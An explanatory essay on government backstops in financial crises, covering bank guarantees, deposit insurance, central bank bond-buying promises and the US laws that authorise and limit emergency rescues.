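Selection has a larger effect on the estimates of cost. Governments tend to use guarantees in the worst crises, which would have been expensive anyway. Patrick Honohan and Daniela Klingebiel's 2003 study of 40 countries implies that crises would have cost governments about half as much without blanket guarantees. Laeven and Valencia also found that crises with guarantees cost more. But after they allowed for the severity of the crisis and for heavy central bank lending, the guarantee by itself no longer added significantly to the cost. Costs were high when a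 guarantee followed months of heavy lending.

Indonesia spent 56.8% of a year's GDP on its crisis. About two-thirds went into recapitalizing banks, and much of that covered bad loans that state-owned banks had accumulated over nearly a decade. The guarantee could not have caused those losses, although it may have made the state pay for more of them. The study compared only about 40 crises, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of guarantees on cost.

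### Ireland and Sweden

Irish banks had borrowed heavily abroad to lend against property. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, that funding began to dry up. On 29 September the shares of Anglo Irish Bank, the most aggressive property lender, fell by almost half, and the bank was close to running out of cash. The financial regulator believed the banks were solvent and only short of cash. Ministers and officials met through the night, and by morning the government had guaranteed for two years nearly everything that six Irish banks owed, about €400 billion, or more than twice the country's GDP. The finance minister, Brian Lenihan, called it the cheapest bailout in the world so far.

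The guarantee worked at first, and Laeven and Valencia describe a large movement of deposits from Britain to Irish banks. But the banks were insolvent. The government nationalized Anglo Irish in January 2009. A new state agency then bought property loans with a face value of €74 billion from the banks for only about €32 billion, which exposed the size of the losses. As the guarantee's original two-year term ran out in September 2010, large depositors and lenders withdrew, and the banks came to depend on central bank loans. In November, Ireland accepted an €85 billion rescue programme, mostly financed by the IMF and other European countries.

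Ireland eventually put €64 billion into its banks, more than half of it into Anglo Irish and a small building society. The state auditor has estimated the net cost at a little over €40 billion.

Most of these losses came from loans that the banks had made before September 2008, so the guarantee mainly determined who would pay for them. Honohan, by then governor of Ireland's central bank, concluded in a 2010 inquiry that the government had needed an extensive guarantee but had not needed to cover existing long-term bonds and subordinated debt (debt that a failed bank repays only after its other debts). Someone whose bond matures in four years cannot join a run, so guaranteeing it does little to stop one. Excluding these bonds would have saved money, but probably only a modest part of the total cost. The European Central Bank also opposed imposing losses on senior bondholders after the guarantee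 expired.

Sweden's guarantee of 24 September 1992 was almost as broad. It covered everyone except shareholders and lasted 46 months. Sweden had no deposit insurance at the time. The main opposition party supported the guarantee, so creditors did not have to worry that an election would end it. The central bank also deposited part of its foreign currency reserves with the banks, which helped them repay foreign lenders. Even so, the banks' foreign debts fell sharply, and their borrowing from the central bank dropped and then rose again when investors speculated against the krona.

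| | Sweden, 1991–95 | Ireland, 2008–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending on the banks, before recoveries | 3.6% of GDP | 37.6% of GDP |
| Output lost over four years, compared with trend | 32.9% of one year's GDP | 107.7% of one year's GDP |

These figures come from Laeven and Valencia's crisis database, and the output losses include the effects of everything else that went wrong in those years. Sweden worked out how much its banks had lost soon after it issued the guarantee, while Ireland took about two years. But the Irish losses were much larger relative to the economy, and Ireland had no currency of its own to devalue. Examining the Irish banks faster would have revealed the losses sooner, but most of them would have remained.

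### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, whose accounts were often far above the insurance limit. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and by the end of 2022 their market value had fallen by almost as much as the bank's capital. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday. They asked for another $100 billion on Friday, and regulators closed the bank that morning.

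Laeven and Valencia note that about 90% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York were uninsured. On Friday the FDIC said uninsured customers of Silicon Valley Bank would receive part of their money within a week, so they might lose the rest. Customers of Signature withdrew more than $10 billion, about a fifth of its deposits, within two days. The FDIC looked for a buyer for Silicon Valley Bank over the weekend but found none.

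On Sunday evening the authorities used a legal exception for threats to the whole system and announced that all depositors at both banks would have their money on Monday. Shareholders and some creditors got no such protection. The Federal Reserve also opened its temporary lending facility, which offered loans of up to a year so that other banks with similar losses would not have to sell their bonds.

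The announcement did not stop every run. In 2024, Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner used payments data to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that month, and some of the runs continued on Monday. Most of these banks survived by borrowing. The guarantee formally covered only two banks, and officials were unclear about the rest. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said on 21 March that similar action could be warranted for other banks, but the next day she told senators that she had not considered insuring all deposits. First Republic, another bank with many uninsured deposits, failed on 1 May.

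The FDIC estimated in November 2023 that covering the uninsured depositors had cost its fund about $16 billion. It billed about 110 larger banking companies for the money, so taxpayers paid nothing directly, although those companies may have passed some of the cost on to their customers.

### How much time a fast run leaves

Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion in deposits in about ten days before it failed in September 2008. Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in one day, and the next morning its customers asked for about another 60% of the original total. Withdrawals at that rate would have used up the example bank's $25 in cash on the first day. The second day's requests would have brought the total to about $85, more than the $70 the bank could raise by selling everything.

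Officials had about three days between the start of the run and their announcement, and most of the banking system was shut for two of them. In that time they had to judge whether the run would spread, look for a buyer and obtain the approvals the law required. A run that began on a Monday would have given them less time. Since July 2023 the Federal Reserve has also operated an instant payment service that works at weekends, so a weekend may now slow withdrawals less.

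A government can gain time by closing the banks, as Greece did for three weeks in 2015, but this stops many ordinary payments as well as withdrawals. Otherwise, it has to make the useful decisions before the run, such as how much to insure and which assets banks should pledge to the central bank in advance.

### Does insurance make banks take more risk?

Suppose a bank owes $100 to insured depositors. Safe loans would return $105 and leave its owners with $5. Risky loans would return $130 or $70 with equal probability, an average of only $100. The owners would still prefer the risky loans, because they would get $30 if the loans did well and nothing if they did badly, an average of $15. The insurer would cover the $30 shortfall if the loans did badly, an average loss of $15. Uninsured depositors who understood this would demand more interest or withdraw their money, but insured depositors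 have no reason to do either.

In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2002), Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where coverage was more generous, where governments had freed banks to set their own interest rates, and where a government rather than the banks ran the scheme. It was weaker in countries with good legal systems and regulation.

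Countries may adopt deposit insurance because their banks are already fragile, which would also produce a correlation between insurance and crises. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache tested for this and their result held up. However, such tests need a factor that leads countries to adopt insurance without otherwise affecting their banks, and such factors are hard to find. Their measure also counts crises, so it cannot show whether insurance makes them less damaging.

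A later study by Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu (2014) compared the years before the global financial crisis with the crisis itself. Banks in countries with more generous deposit insurance took more risk before the crisis, but banks in countries with insurance were safer during it. The harm in good years outweighed the benefit in the crisis, though good supervision reduced the harm.

The owners in the example would choose the safe loans if they had to put in more of their own money. If the bank owed depositors only $70, safe loans would leave the owners $35 and risky ones an average of $30. Charging risky banks more for insurance has a similar effect, if the insurer can tell which banks are risky. Supervisors also have to close insolvent banks promptly. In the 1980s American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open with insured deposits. Their owners had little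 left to lose and often gambled, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Leaving large deposits uninsured is supposed to make depositors watch their banks. Silicon Valley Bank's customers had good reason to do so, and its published accounts had shown its bond losses for months. But most of those who withdrew their money did so only after the bank announced a sale of securities. The risk that uninsured depositors would leave evidently didn't make the bank's managers careful enough.

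### American proposals to raise the limit

The deposit insurance limit was still $250,000 when United Fidelity failed in November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *United Fidelity Bank fails with $5.4B in deposits*, 2026). The main proposal to change it, the Main Street Depositor Protection Act, would raise the limit for accounts that pay no interest, which businesses use for wages and bills. Its sponsors have reduced the proposed limit from $20 million to $10 million and then to a maximum of $5 million, according to American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try*. The largest banks objected that they would pay higher premiums without getting the higher limit, and some small banks also feared the cost. The latest version protects banks with up to $10 billion in assets from higher premiums for ten years. ICBA (2026), a trade association of community banks, listed the bill as pending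 in committee in the spring. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

A $5 million limit would protect many payrolls, but it would have covered little of the money in Silicon Valley Bank's ten largest accounts, which held $13.3 billion and whose owners could do the bank the most damage by withdrawing. Other bills would instead allow a temporary guarantee of business accounts in an emergency. American Banker's *Deposit insurance reform momentum slows in House* describes one from the Democrat Maxine Waters that would allow the guarantee for nine months. This would avoid insuring large accounts in ordinary years, but officials would again have to act before depositors withdrew their money.

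Congress made a smaller change in a housing law that took effect in July 2026. The law included a provision on reciprocal deposits, in which banks split a large deposit among themselves so that each piece falls under the insurance limit. A company with $5 million, for example, can have $250,000 at each of 20 banks while dealing with only one. The provision extends insurance to more money without changing the official limit. Williams (2026), in *Community banks notch rare victory in housing package*, described it as giving small banks more room to compete for large depositors.

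Some community banks also plan to insure deposits above $250,000 privately. *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* (Wack, 2026) reports that sceptics point to the spotty record of such schemes. In Ohio in March 1985, the failure of one savings bank wiped out a private insurance fund of about $130 million. Depositors ran on the other savings banks the fund insured, and the governor had to close about 70 of them.

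## Why do some announced backstops work while barely being used?

A promise to buy bonds, like a deposit guarantee, can stop a panic without costing anything if the bonds are worth at least the promised price.

### How a believed promise stops a fire sale

Suppose a group of investment funds holds bonds worth $300, financed with $100 of its own money and $200 of loans. The lenders won't let the funds hold bonds worth more than three times their own money. If bond prices fall by 5%, the funds lose $15 and have $85 of their own money left. That supports only $255 of bonds, so they have to sell $30 worth. Suppose also that buyers are scarce, and that every $10 of sales lowers the price by another 1%. The $30 sale then lowers it by 3%, which causes new losses and forces another sale of about $15. By the time the selling stops, a bond that started at $100 costs about $89.50, and forced sales have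 caused roughly half of the fall.

Buyers are scarce partly because they expect prices to fall further. An investor who is sure that a bond will eventually repay $100 still won't pay $95 today if she expects to get it for $90 next week. But if a central bank promises to buy any amount at $94, she can pay $95 and risk losing only $1. If enough investors do the same, they buy everything the funds have to sell, and the central bank doesn't have to buy any bonds itself.

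If the bonds will repay only $80, everyone who knows this sells them to the central bank at $94, and the central bank loses $14 on each bond.

### The European Central Bank in 2012

In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Italy and Spain might default or leave the euro. A bond's yield, the annual return a buyer gets at today's price, rises when the price falls, and Spain's ten-year yield passed 7% in July. Fear of default can help cause a default by making borrowing more expensive. A government that owes 120% of GDP pays 2.4% of GDP a year in interest at a rate of 2%, but 8.4% once it has refinanced all its debt at 7%.

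On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. A week later he said the ECB might buy government bonds, and on 6 September it published the terms of its bond-buying programme, Outright Monetary Transactions. *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set no advance limit on purchases. The ECB would focus on bonds with one to three years left to run, and it intended to accept the same treatment as other bondholders in a default. A country first had to agree to economic conditions with the euro area's rescue fund, and the ECB would stop buying its bonds if it broke them.

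No country applied to the OMT programme, so the ECB bought no bonds under it. *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014) measured how yields moved in the two days starting with each of the three announcements, after allowing for 151 kinds of economic news. Two-year yields fell by a total of 1.75 percentage points in Italy and 2.09 in Spain, while German and French yields hardly moved. About half of the fall followed Draghi's speech, which came before the programme existed. Ten-year yields, which the programme did not target, fell by about half as much.

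Altavilla and colleagues then used a model of four economies to estimate the wider effects. After three years, GDP was 1.5% higher in Italy and 2% higher in Spain than it would have been without the announcements, with a roughly 80% chance in each country that the effect was positive. They assumed that two-year yields would otherwise have stayed about two percentage points higher throughout. The estimates are too high if the panic would have faded on its own, and probably far too low if a country would have left the euro.

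### American corporate bonds in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic froze much of the market in which American companies borrow. Within a month, the extra yield they paid over government bonds, called the spread, rose by 2 percentage points for the safest companies and 3.7 points for those near the bottom of investment grade, the range of credit ratings considered fairly safe. On 23 March the Federal Reserve announced its first programme to buy corporate bonds. One facility would buy new bonds directly from companies, and another would buy existing bonds from investors. Together they could eventually have bought up to $750 billion, with $75 billion from the Treasury to absorb losses.

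*The Primary and Secondary Corporate Credit Facilities* (Boyarchenko, Cox and colleagues, 2022) reports that investment-grade spreads fell by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points in the first week after the announcement, although the Federal Reserve bought nothing for seven weeks. It eventually bought $14 billion of assets from investors through the secondary facility. No company used the primary facility, which charged a 1% fee and set interest rates high enough that healthy companies would borrow more cheaply in a normal market.

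The announcement didn't restore the market completely. Spreads stopped falling in April and fell again only when the purchases began on 12 May. Non-bank dealers also waited until then to return to the riskier bonds. But *The Fed Takes on Corporate Credit Risk* (Gilchrist, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that the announcements reduced spreads even on bonds with maturities too long for the Federal Reserve to buy. The purchases themselves lowered spreads on eligible bonds by only 0.03 points more than on ineligible ones.

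Congress also approved about $3 trillion of spending in the first half of 2020, so the recovery over several months is weak evidence that the facilities worked. The first-day reaction is better evidence, because investment-grade bonds gained about 7%, or some $500 billion, far more than $14 billion of purchases could explain.

### What option prices show about the promise

*Whatever It Takes?* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2023) argues that investors were paying for the further support they expected from the Federal Reserve if things got worse. The paper measures this using put options, which give their owner the right to sell something at a set price and so pay out when its market price falls below it. Suppose the right to sell a bond at $71 costs 10 cents more than the right to sell it at $70. The first option pays $1 more whenever the bond ends below $70, so investors are treating that outcome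 as about 10% likely, after an adjustment for risk. Repeating this at many prices gives the range of outcomes that investors had in mind.

Haddad and colleagues compared this range before and after the announcement, matching outcomes by rank. For example, if the worst tenth of outcomes lay below $70 before and below $94.50 after, investors expected the policy to raise prices by 35% in that situation. They found expected support close to that for a market that would otherwise have fallen by 30%, and about 1% for a market that would otherwise have risen by 10%. The extra support in bad outcomes explained slightly more than half of the day's gain.

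They also used these figures to estimate how many bonds investors expected the Federal Reserve to buy. If buying 1% of the market raises prices by 5%, which is at the high end of other estimates, the expected purchases were about $500 billion in the bad outcome, $80 billion if prices stayed flat and $16 billion if prices rose by 10%. The market recovered, and actual purchases were close to $16 billion.

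The method assumes that the announcement did not change investors' general attitude to risk. Shares and riskier corporate bonds did not respond to the announcement, which supports this assumption. Allowing for a change in risk attitude among specialists in investment-grade bonds reduced the estimated support by about a third but did not alter its shape. Option prices cannot show whether investors expected enormous purchases in a crash or thought the promise would prevent the crash.

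Promises seem to have mattered in other rescues too. When the US government announced capital and guarantees for banks in October 2008, the promise of extra support if conditions worsened explained 46% of the rise in financial shares. For the ECB, it explained 9% of the reaction to Draghi's speech and 37% of the reaction a week later, when he mentioned bond purchases. The ECB figures are less reliable because there were no suitable options on Italian or Spanish bonds, so the estimates use options on shares instead.

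### Money market funds in 2008

Money market funds invest in short-term debt and let savers withdraw at $1 a share, so many people treat them like bank accounts. One fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman Brothers' debt when Lehman failed. On 16 September 2008 it announced that its shares were worth 97 cents. Investors withdrew $439 billion from money market funds in about three weeks, including safer ones, according to the New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a Yale case study.

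On 19 September the Treasury announced that it would guarantee investors in the funds in return for a small fee. It backed the guarantee with $50 billion from an exchange-rate fund, a use that was legally doubtful. The guarantee came to cover $3.2 trillion, so the backing amounted to less than 2 cents per dollar. It covered only money already in the funds that day, so that savers would not pull their deposits out of banks to get it. It also excluded funds whose shares had already fallen below 99.5 cents. A fund that claimed on the guarantee had to close and sell its assets, which gave its parent company a strong reason to cover small losses itself.

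When the programme ended a year later, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (2009) reported no losses and about $1.2 billion in fees. The Federal Reserve also helped stop the run. On the day the Treasury announced the guarantee, the Federal Reserve offered to lend banks the money to buy assets from the funds, and it lent about $150 billion within two weeks.

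### British government bonds in 2022

Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds in the British crisis worked much like the funds in the example. They held long-term government bonds, called gilts, for pension schemes and financed part of them with loans. After the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022, long-term gilt yields rose by 1.3 percentage points within days. In the speech *Looking through a glass onion*, Bank of England official Hauser (2023) called this three times the size of any comparable move. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank, wrote that LDI funds might have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts in a short time, when normal trading was about £12 billion a day.

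On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until 14 October. It capped the prices it would pay so that only sellers under pressure would have much reason to sell to it. Yields on long-term gilts fell by about a percentage point that day. Stapleton's *Bank of England announces additional measures to support LDI and gilt market* reports that after eight auctions the Bank had offered to buy £40 billion and had bought only about £5 billion.

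The Bank had not offered to buy inflation-linked gilts, which the funds were also selling, and yields climbed again as the deadline approached. On 10 October it doubled the maximum size of the remaining auctions, and the next day it added inflation-linked gilts. Its purchases totalled £19.3 billion. The Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* says that the Bank had sold them all by January 2023.

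Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, estimate that forced sales caused about half of the fall in gilt prices. The pension schemes had plenty of money but could not get it into their LDI funds fast enough. Lending to the schemes might therefore have been cheaper. mallowstreet's *Would BoE loans to pension funds have stopped the 2022 gilts spiral?* describes a model in which loans that the schemes must put into their LDI funds have the same effect on the market with about a quarter of the money.

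### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, private companies with a public purpose, owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of American mortgages. After their share prices collapsed in July 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for the power to lend to them and buy their shares without a fixed limit. He told senators that "if you've got a bazooka, and people know you've got it", you may never have to use it. Congress passed the law, and the president signed it on 30 July.

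On 7 September, less than six weeks later, the government took control of both companies. The Treasury promised each up to $100 billion and later raised the limit. By 2012 the two companies had together drawn about $187 billion.

Over 2008, the companies lost more than the combined capital of about $84 billion they had reported in June, as house prices fell and borrowers defaulted. The new power also frightened off investors who might have supplied more capital, since a government rescue could wipe out existing shareholders. The backstop did protect the companies' bondholders, who were paid in full, but only after the Treasury had used it.

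### When a promise is enough

| Backstop | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| ECB bond purchases, 2012 | no fixed limit | nothing |
| US money market fund guarantee, 2008 | $50 billion behind $3.2 trillion | nothing |
| US corporate bond facilities, 2020 | $750 billion | $14 billion |
| UK gilt purchases, 2022 | about £90 billion over all auctions | £19.3 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | no fixed limit | about $187 billion |

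To work while barely being used, a backstop mainly needs the real losses to be small compared with the losses people fear. Most money market funds were sound, so $50 billion could plausibly protect $3.2 trillion. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have needed the money even if nobody had panicked, so a large or unlimited promise was evidently not enough by itself.

Investors must also believe that the institution making the promise can afford it. The ECB can create euros, so it could credibly promise support without naming a limit. Dominguez and Foschi studied pandemic announcements by 22 central banks and found that a bank's first open-ended announcement lowered government bond yields more than announcements with a stated limit did.

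The promised support has to cover what people are selling and last until they no longer need to sell. The Bank of England's first offer fell short on both counts, although its deadline also pushed the funds to raise money quickly. Strict terms help discourage institutions from using a backstop. For example, any money market fund that claimed on its guarantee had to close. But strict terms can also deter new private investors that an institution needs, if the terms threaten to wipe them out.

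These five cases are famous, so they cannot show how often such promises succeed. People may also forget a failed promise and remember only the rescue that followed it.

### What an unused promise can cost

The public spent $14 billion to raise the market value of bonds by $500 billion. If Haddad and colleagues interpreted option prices correctly, it also took on the risk of having to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds in a collapsing market.

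The promise can also affect behaviour after the crisis. Before the Federal Reserve stepped in, fear of a crash in corporate bonds tended to rise with fear of a crash in shares. From April 2020 the two no longer rose together, and corporate spreads fell well below the level that share options implied. Companies sold a record $1.9 trillion of investment-grade bonds that year. The programme was meant to help companies borrow, but investors who expect another rescue may keep lending too cheaply to those that already have too much debt. The evidence for lasting harm is only suggestive. Haddad, Moreira and Muir wrote in their 2023 draft that such promises "persistently distort" prices, but in the published version (2025) they wrote "alter".

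Once investors expect support, announcing it has less effect. Starting in March 2020, the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds within three weeks, but yields moved little relative to the amount it bought. Haddad and colleagues suggest that investors already expected the purchases because the Federal Reserve had made similar ones after 2008.

The congressional panel that reviewed the 2008 guarantee of money market funds warned that investors would expect the government to step in the next time the funds were in trouble. In March 2020 investors rushed to withdraw from the riskier funds, and the Federal Reserve opened another emergency lending facility to support the funds.

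## What laws permit emergency rescues, and how were they narrowed afterwards?

Creditors have little reason to believe an official who promises support without the legal power to provide it. Most American financial rescues since 2008 have relied on four laws. One lets the Federal Reserve lend outside the banking system, another lets the FDIC protect creditors it would normally leave with losses, and a third gives the Treasury its own emergency fund. The fourth, passed during the 2008 crisis, created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which paid for the public capital put into banks.

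### Federal Reserve loans outside the banking system

Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932. It let five of the Federal Reserve's seven governors authorize a loan, in "unusual and exigent circumstances", to any person or company that could not borrow enough from banks. The collateral only had to satisfy the regional Reserve Bank making the loan. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve: Emergency Lending* (2020) counts 123 such loans to businesses from 1932 to 1936, worth $1.5 million in total. The Federal Reserve did not lend to a non-bank under this power again until 2008.

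In November 2008 the Federal Reserve had $710 billion of loans outstanding under section 13(3). Most of this went through programmes open to a whole class of borrowers, such as securities dealers. But it also rescued individual firms. It lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take over the investment bank Bear Stearns, and it gave the insurer AIG an $85 billion credit line. Section 13(3) allowed loans but not purchases, so the Federal Reserve set up new companies and lent them the money to buy these firms' bad assets.

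The Federal Reserve did not rescue Lehman Brothers. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, later testified that Lehman had too little collateral, although some of the other rescues raised similar doubts. The law left the Federal Reserve to judge whether a borrower's collateral was sufficient, which is why people still argue about whether it could have saved Lehman.

The Federal Reserve got all its money back and made more than $30 billion. Many members of Congress still objected to a central bank choosing which firms to save, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewrote the section. Under the current text, published by the Federal Reserve, loans must go through a programme with "broad-based eligibility" that the Treasury secretary has already approved. A programme designed to save one company, or to take assets off its books, does not qualify. Within seven days, the Federal Reserve must tell two congressional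 committees who borrowed, how much and against what collateral.

The act also bars insolvent borrowers, but it counts a firm as insolvent only if it is already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. A company that owes more than its assets are worth would pass this test if it had not yet filed. The Federal Reserve's 2015 rule is stricter. It requires that at least five firms be eligible for any programme and that borrowers have kept up with their debts for 90 days, and it lets the Federal Reserve decide for itself that an applicant is insolvent.

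Congress also created an alternative to rescuing a firm like AIG. Under the "orderly liquidation authority", which has not yet been used, the FDIC can take over a failing financial company and borrow from the Treasury to keep its essential parts running, while shareholders and creditors take the losses.

### The FDIC's systemic risk exception

Since 1991 the FDIC has had to deal with each failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Suppose a bank fails with $85 of assets and $100 of deposits, half of them insured. The FDIC pays the insured depositors $50, takes over their claims on the bank and recovers $42.50, so it loses $7.50. The uninsured depositors lose the other $7.50. If the FDIC protects the uninsured depositors too, it loses the whole $15.

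The FDIC can choose a more expensive way to resolve a failed bank only under the systemic risk exception. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's must recommend using the exception in writing. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then find that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Other banks must repay any loss through a special charge.

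Officials have invoked the exception six times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures: The FDIC's Systemic Risk Exception* (2026). Congress wrote the exception for failing banks, but none of the five uses in 2008 and 2009 involved a bank that the FDIC had taken over. In one, the FDIC helped guarantee $306 billion of assets at Citigroup, which stayed open. In another, it supported the whole industry by guaranteeing banks' new debt and business accounts of any size, in a program that healthy banks could join.

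The Dodd-Frank Act therefore restricted the exception to banks in receivership, which the FDIC has already closed and taken over. It created a separate procedure for guaranteeing the debt of solvent banks. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury must agree that the guarantee is needed, and Congress must then approve the maximum amount by joint resolution.

The sixth use, in March 2023, fitted the narrower rule because Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were both in receivership.

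### The Treasury's own fund

Congress created the Exchange Stabilization Fund in 1934, giving the Treasury $2 billion from revaluing the country's gold to manage the dollar's exchange rate. The fund keeps its own earnings and needs no annual vote. The Treasury secretary can use it to deal in gold, currencies and securities with only the president's approval, and no other official can review the decision. One of the few limits is that a loan to a foreign government cannot last more than six months unless the president tells Congress that the circumstances are exceptional.

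In September 2008 the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to back its guarantee of money market funds. It argued that protecting money market funds would protect the dollar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* (2020). Two weeks later, in the act that created TARP, Congress prohibited the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for such a guarantee again, but let the existing one continue.

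The ban is narrow, so the Treasury can still use the fund to absorb losses on Federal Reserve programmes or to support foreign governments. In 2025 it agreed to swap up to $20 billion for Argentine pesos. Argentina drew $2.5 billion in October and repaid it in December, but the arrangement was still active in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026). That month Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Treasury to end it, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She called it a bailout of hedge fund investors, timed to help Argentina's president before an election.

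The fund is also small for a financial crisis. In February 2026 it held $23.5 billion of Treasury securities and $4.3 billion in foreign currencies. Its largest holding was about $175 billion of a reserve asset issued by the IMF, which the Treasury has to exchange for dollars before it can spend the money at home.

### The 2008 act

The other three laws did not let anyone put large amounts of public capital into banks. On 20 September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets, with a clause that would have stopped courts from reviewing his decisions. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, and American shares fell by almost 9% that day. The House passed a revised bill on 3 October.

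The final act released the money in stages and gave Congress a chance to block the last $350 billion. It also created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. But the act defined a "troubled asset" broadly enough to include any financial instrument that the Treasury, after consulting the Federal Reserve, thought it had to buy for financial stability. Within two weeks the Treasury was using the money to buy bank shares instead of mortgages. In December, a week after a bill to help the carmakers died in the Senate, President Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion from TARP.

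Congress lowered the ceiling to $475 billion in 2010, and the power to make new commitments expired that October. The Treasury would need new legislation to recapitalize the banking system again.

### What the CARES Act restored for a time

Congress passed the CARES Act in late March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the economy. Until the end of that year, the act allowed the Treasury to guarantee money market funds again and gave the FDIC advance approval to guarantee bank debt and business accounts, but officials used neither power.

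The act also gave the Exchange Stabilization Fund $500 billion, of which at least $454 billion could support Federal Reserve programmes. This money helped the Federal Reserve get around two legal limits. The Federal Reserve cannot buy corporate bonds directly, so it again lent to a company it had set up, which bought the bonds. Its loans also need good collateral, and the Treasury's money helped meet this requirement by absorbing the first losses. If such a company buys $100 of bonds with $10 from the Treasury and $90 from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Reserve loses money only if the bonds lose more than a tenth of their value.

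The Congressional Research Service doubted that this met the aim of protecting taxpayers, because they also bear the Treasury's losses. By 2026, only the programme for loans to smaller companies could still cause the Treasury losses, and the others had made a profit.

In November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend the programmes backed by the act, although the Federal Reserve wanted to keep them. Congress then took back $429 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* describes how Congress also barred the Federal Reserve from reopening the programmes for corporate bonds, municipal debt and smaller companies.

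### The dispute over crisis powers

| Measure | Example | Possible now without a vote in Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve loans to a whole market | securities dealers, 2008 and 2020 | yes, with Treasury approval |
| Covering uninsured depositors at a failed bank | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | yes |
| Federal Reserve loan to save one firm | AIG, 2008 | no |
| Guarantee of new debt at all banks | FDIC programme, 2008 | no |
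| Treasury guarantee of money market funds | 2008 | no |
| Large-scale public capital for banks | TARP, 2008 | no |

Bernanke, Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008 and then succeeded Paulson at the Treasury, argued in *Firefighting* (2019) that the government will have weaker tools in the next panic. They accept that banks now hold more capital, which makes a panic less likely. But they worry that officials would have to ask Congress for help when rescues are least popular and even a day's delay matters. They especially want Congress to restore the power to guarantee bank debt.

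Bernanke had been less worried about losing the power to lend to single firms. He once wrote that the orderly liquidation authority made such loans unnecessary and that Congress had "appropriately" ended them. His argument is most convincing when one firm fails in an otherwise calm market. In a panic, imposing losses on that firm's creditors could make the creditors of similar firms run.

Other critics think Congress left the Federal Reserve too much power. Jeb Hensarling, a Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, said the Dodd-Frank Act had failed to rein in emergency lending. The House twice passed bills to tighten section 13(3) further, but neither became law. Janet Yellen, then head of the Federal Reserve, said the restrictions would in effect repeal its remaining ability to act in a crisis. More recently, The Daily Economy's *Warsh or Not, The Fed's Next Chair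 Will Inherit Too Much Power* argues that the Federal Reserve keeps accumulating emergency powers that never expire and answers to Congress for little of what it does. The complaint about accountability is weaker than the one about accumulating powers, because emergency lending requires Treasury approval and prompt reporting.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether investors believe the restrictions will last through a crisis. If they do, they should lend more carefully to firms that nobody can rescue. If they expect Congress to restore the powers once a crisis is bad enough, the restrictions will only delay a rescue without making investors more careful. The CARES Act gave them some reason to expect this, although lawmakers can justify a rescue more easily in a pandemic than when a bank has made bad loans.

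### The narrowed powers in 2020 and 2023

The limits did little to slow the Federal Reserve in March 2020. It announced six programmes under section 13(3) before the CARES Act became law, including the corporate bond facilities, which went beyond anything it had done in 2008. Money market funds got help from a lending programme instead of a guarantee. But the whole economy was in trouble, so broad programmes suited the problem, and no giant financial firm was about to fail. Congress also provided money within weeks. We can therefore learn little from the episode about how officials would handle another failing firm like AIG.

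Over one weekend in March 2023, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury obtained every approval needed for the systemic risk exception. The Federal Reserve's new lending programme was open to all banks with suitable bonds, so it met the broad eligibility test. Lending against the bonds' face value stretched the collateral rule, although the borrower's other assets and $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund gave further protection.

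GAO, the audit office of Congress, concluded in January 2025 that using the exception had probably helped prevent further instability. The Congressional Research Service also presents the opposing argument that the two banks' failures posed little risk on their own, that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals, and that officials with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers". If a government can treat two mid-sized banks as a threat to the whole system, the required approvals limit its use of the exception less than they appear to.

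One limit that did matter in 2023 was the need for an act of Congress to extend the guarantee beyond the two failed banks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that President Biden nevertheless told Americans they could be confident their deposits would be there when they needed them. The limit left large depositors at other banks in doubt, which is probably the best evidence for Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson's argument, although First Republic had losses that a guarantee would not have removed.

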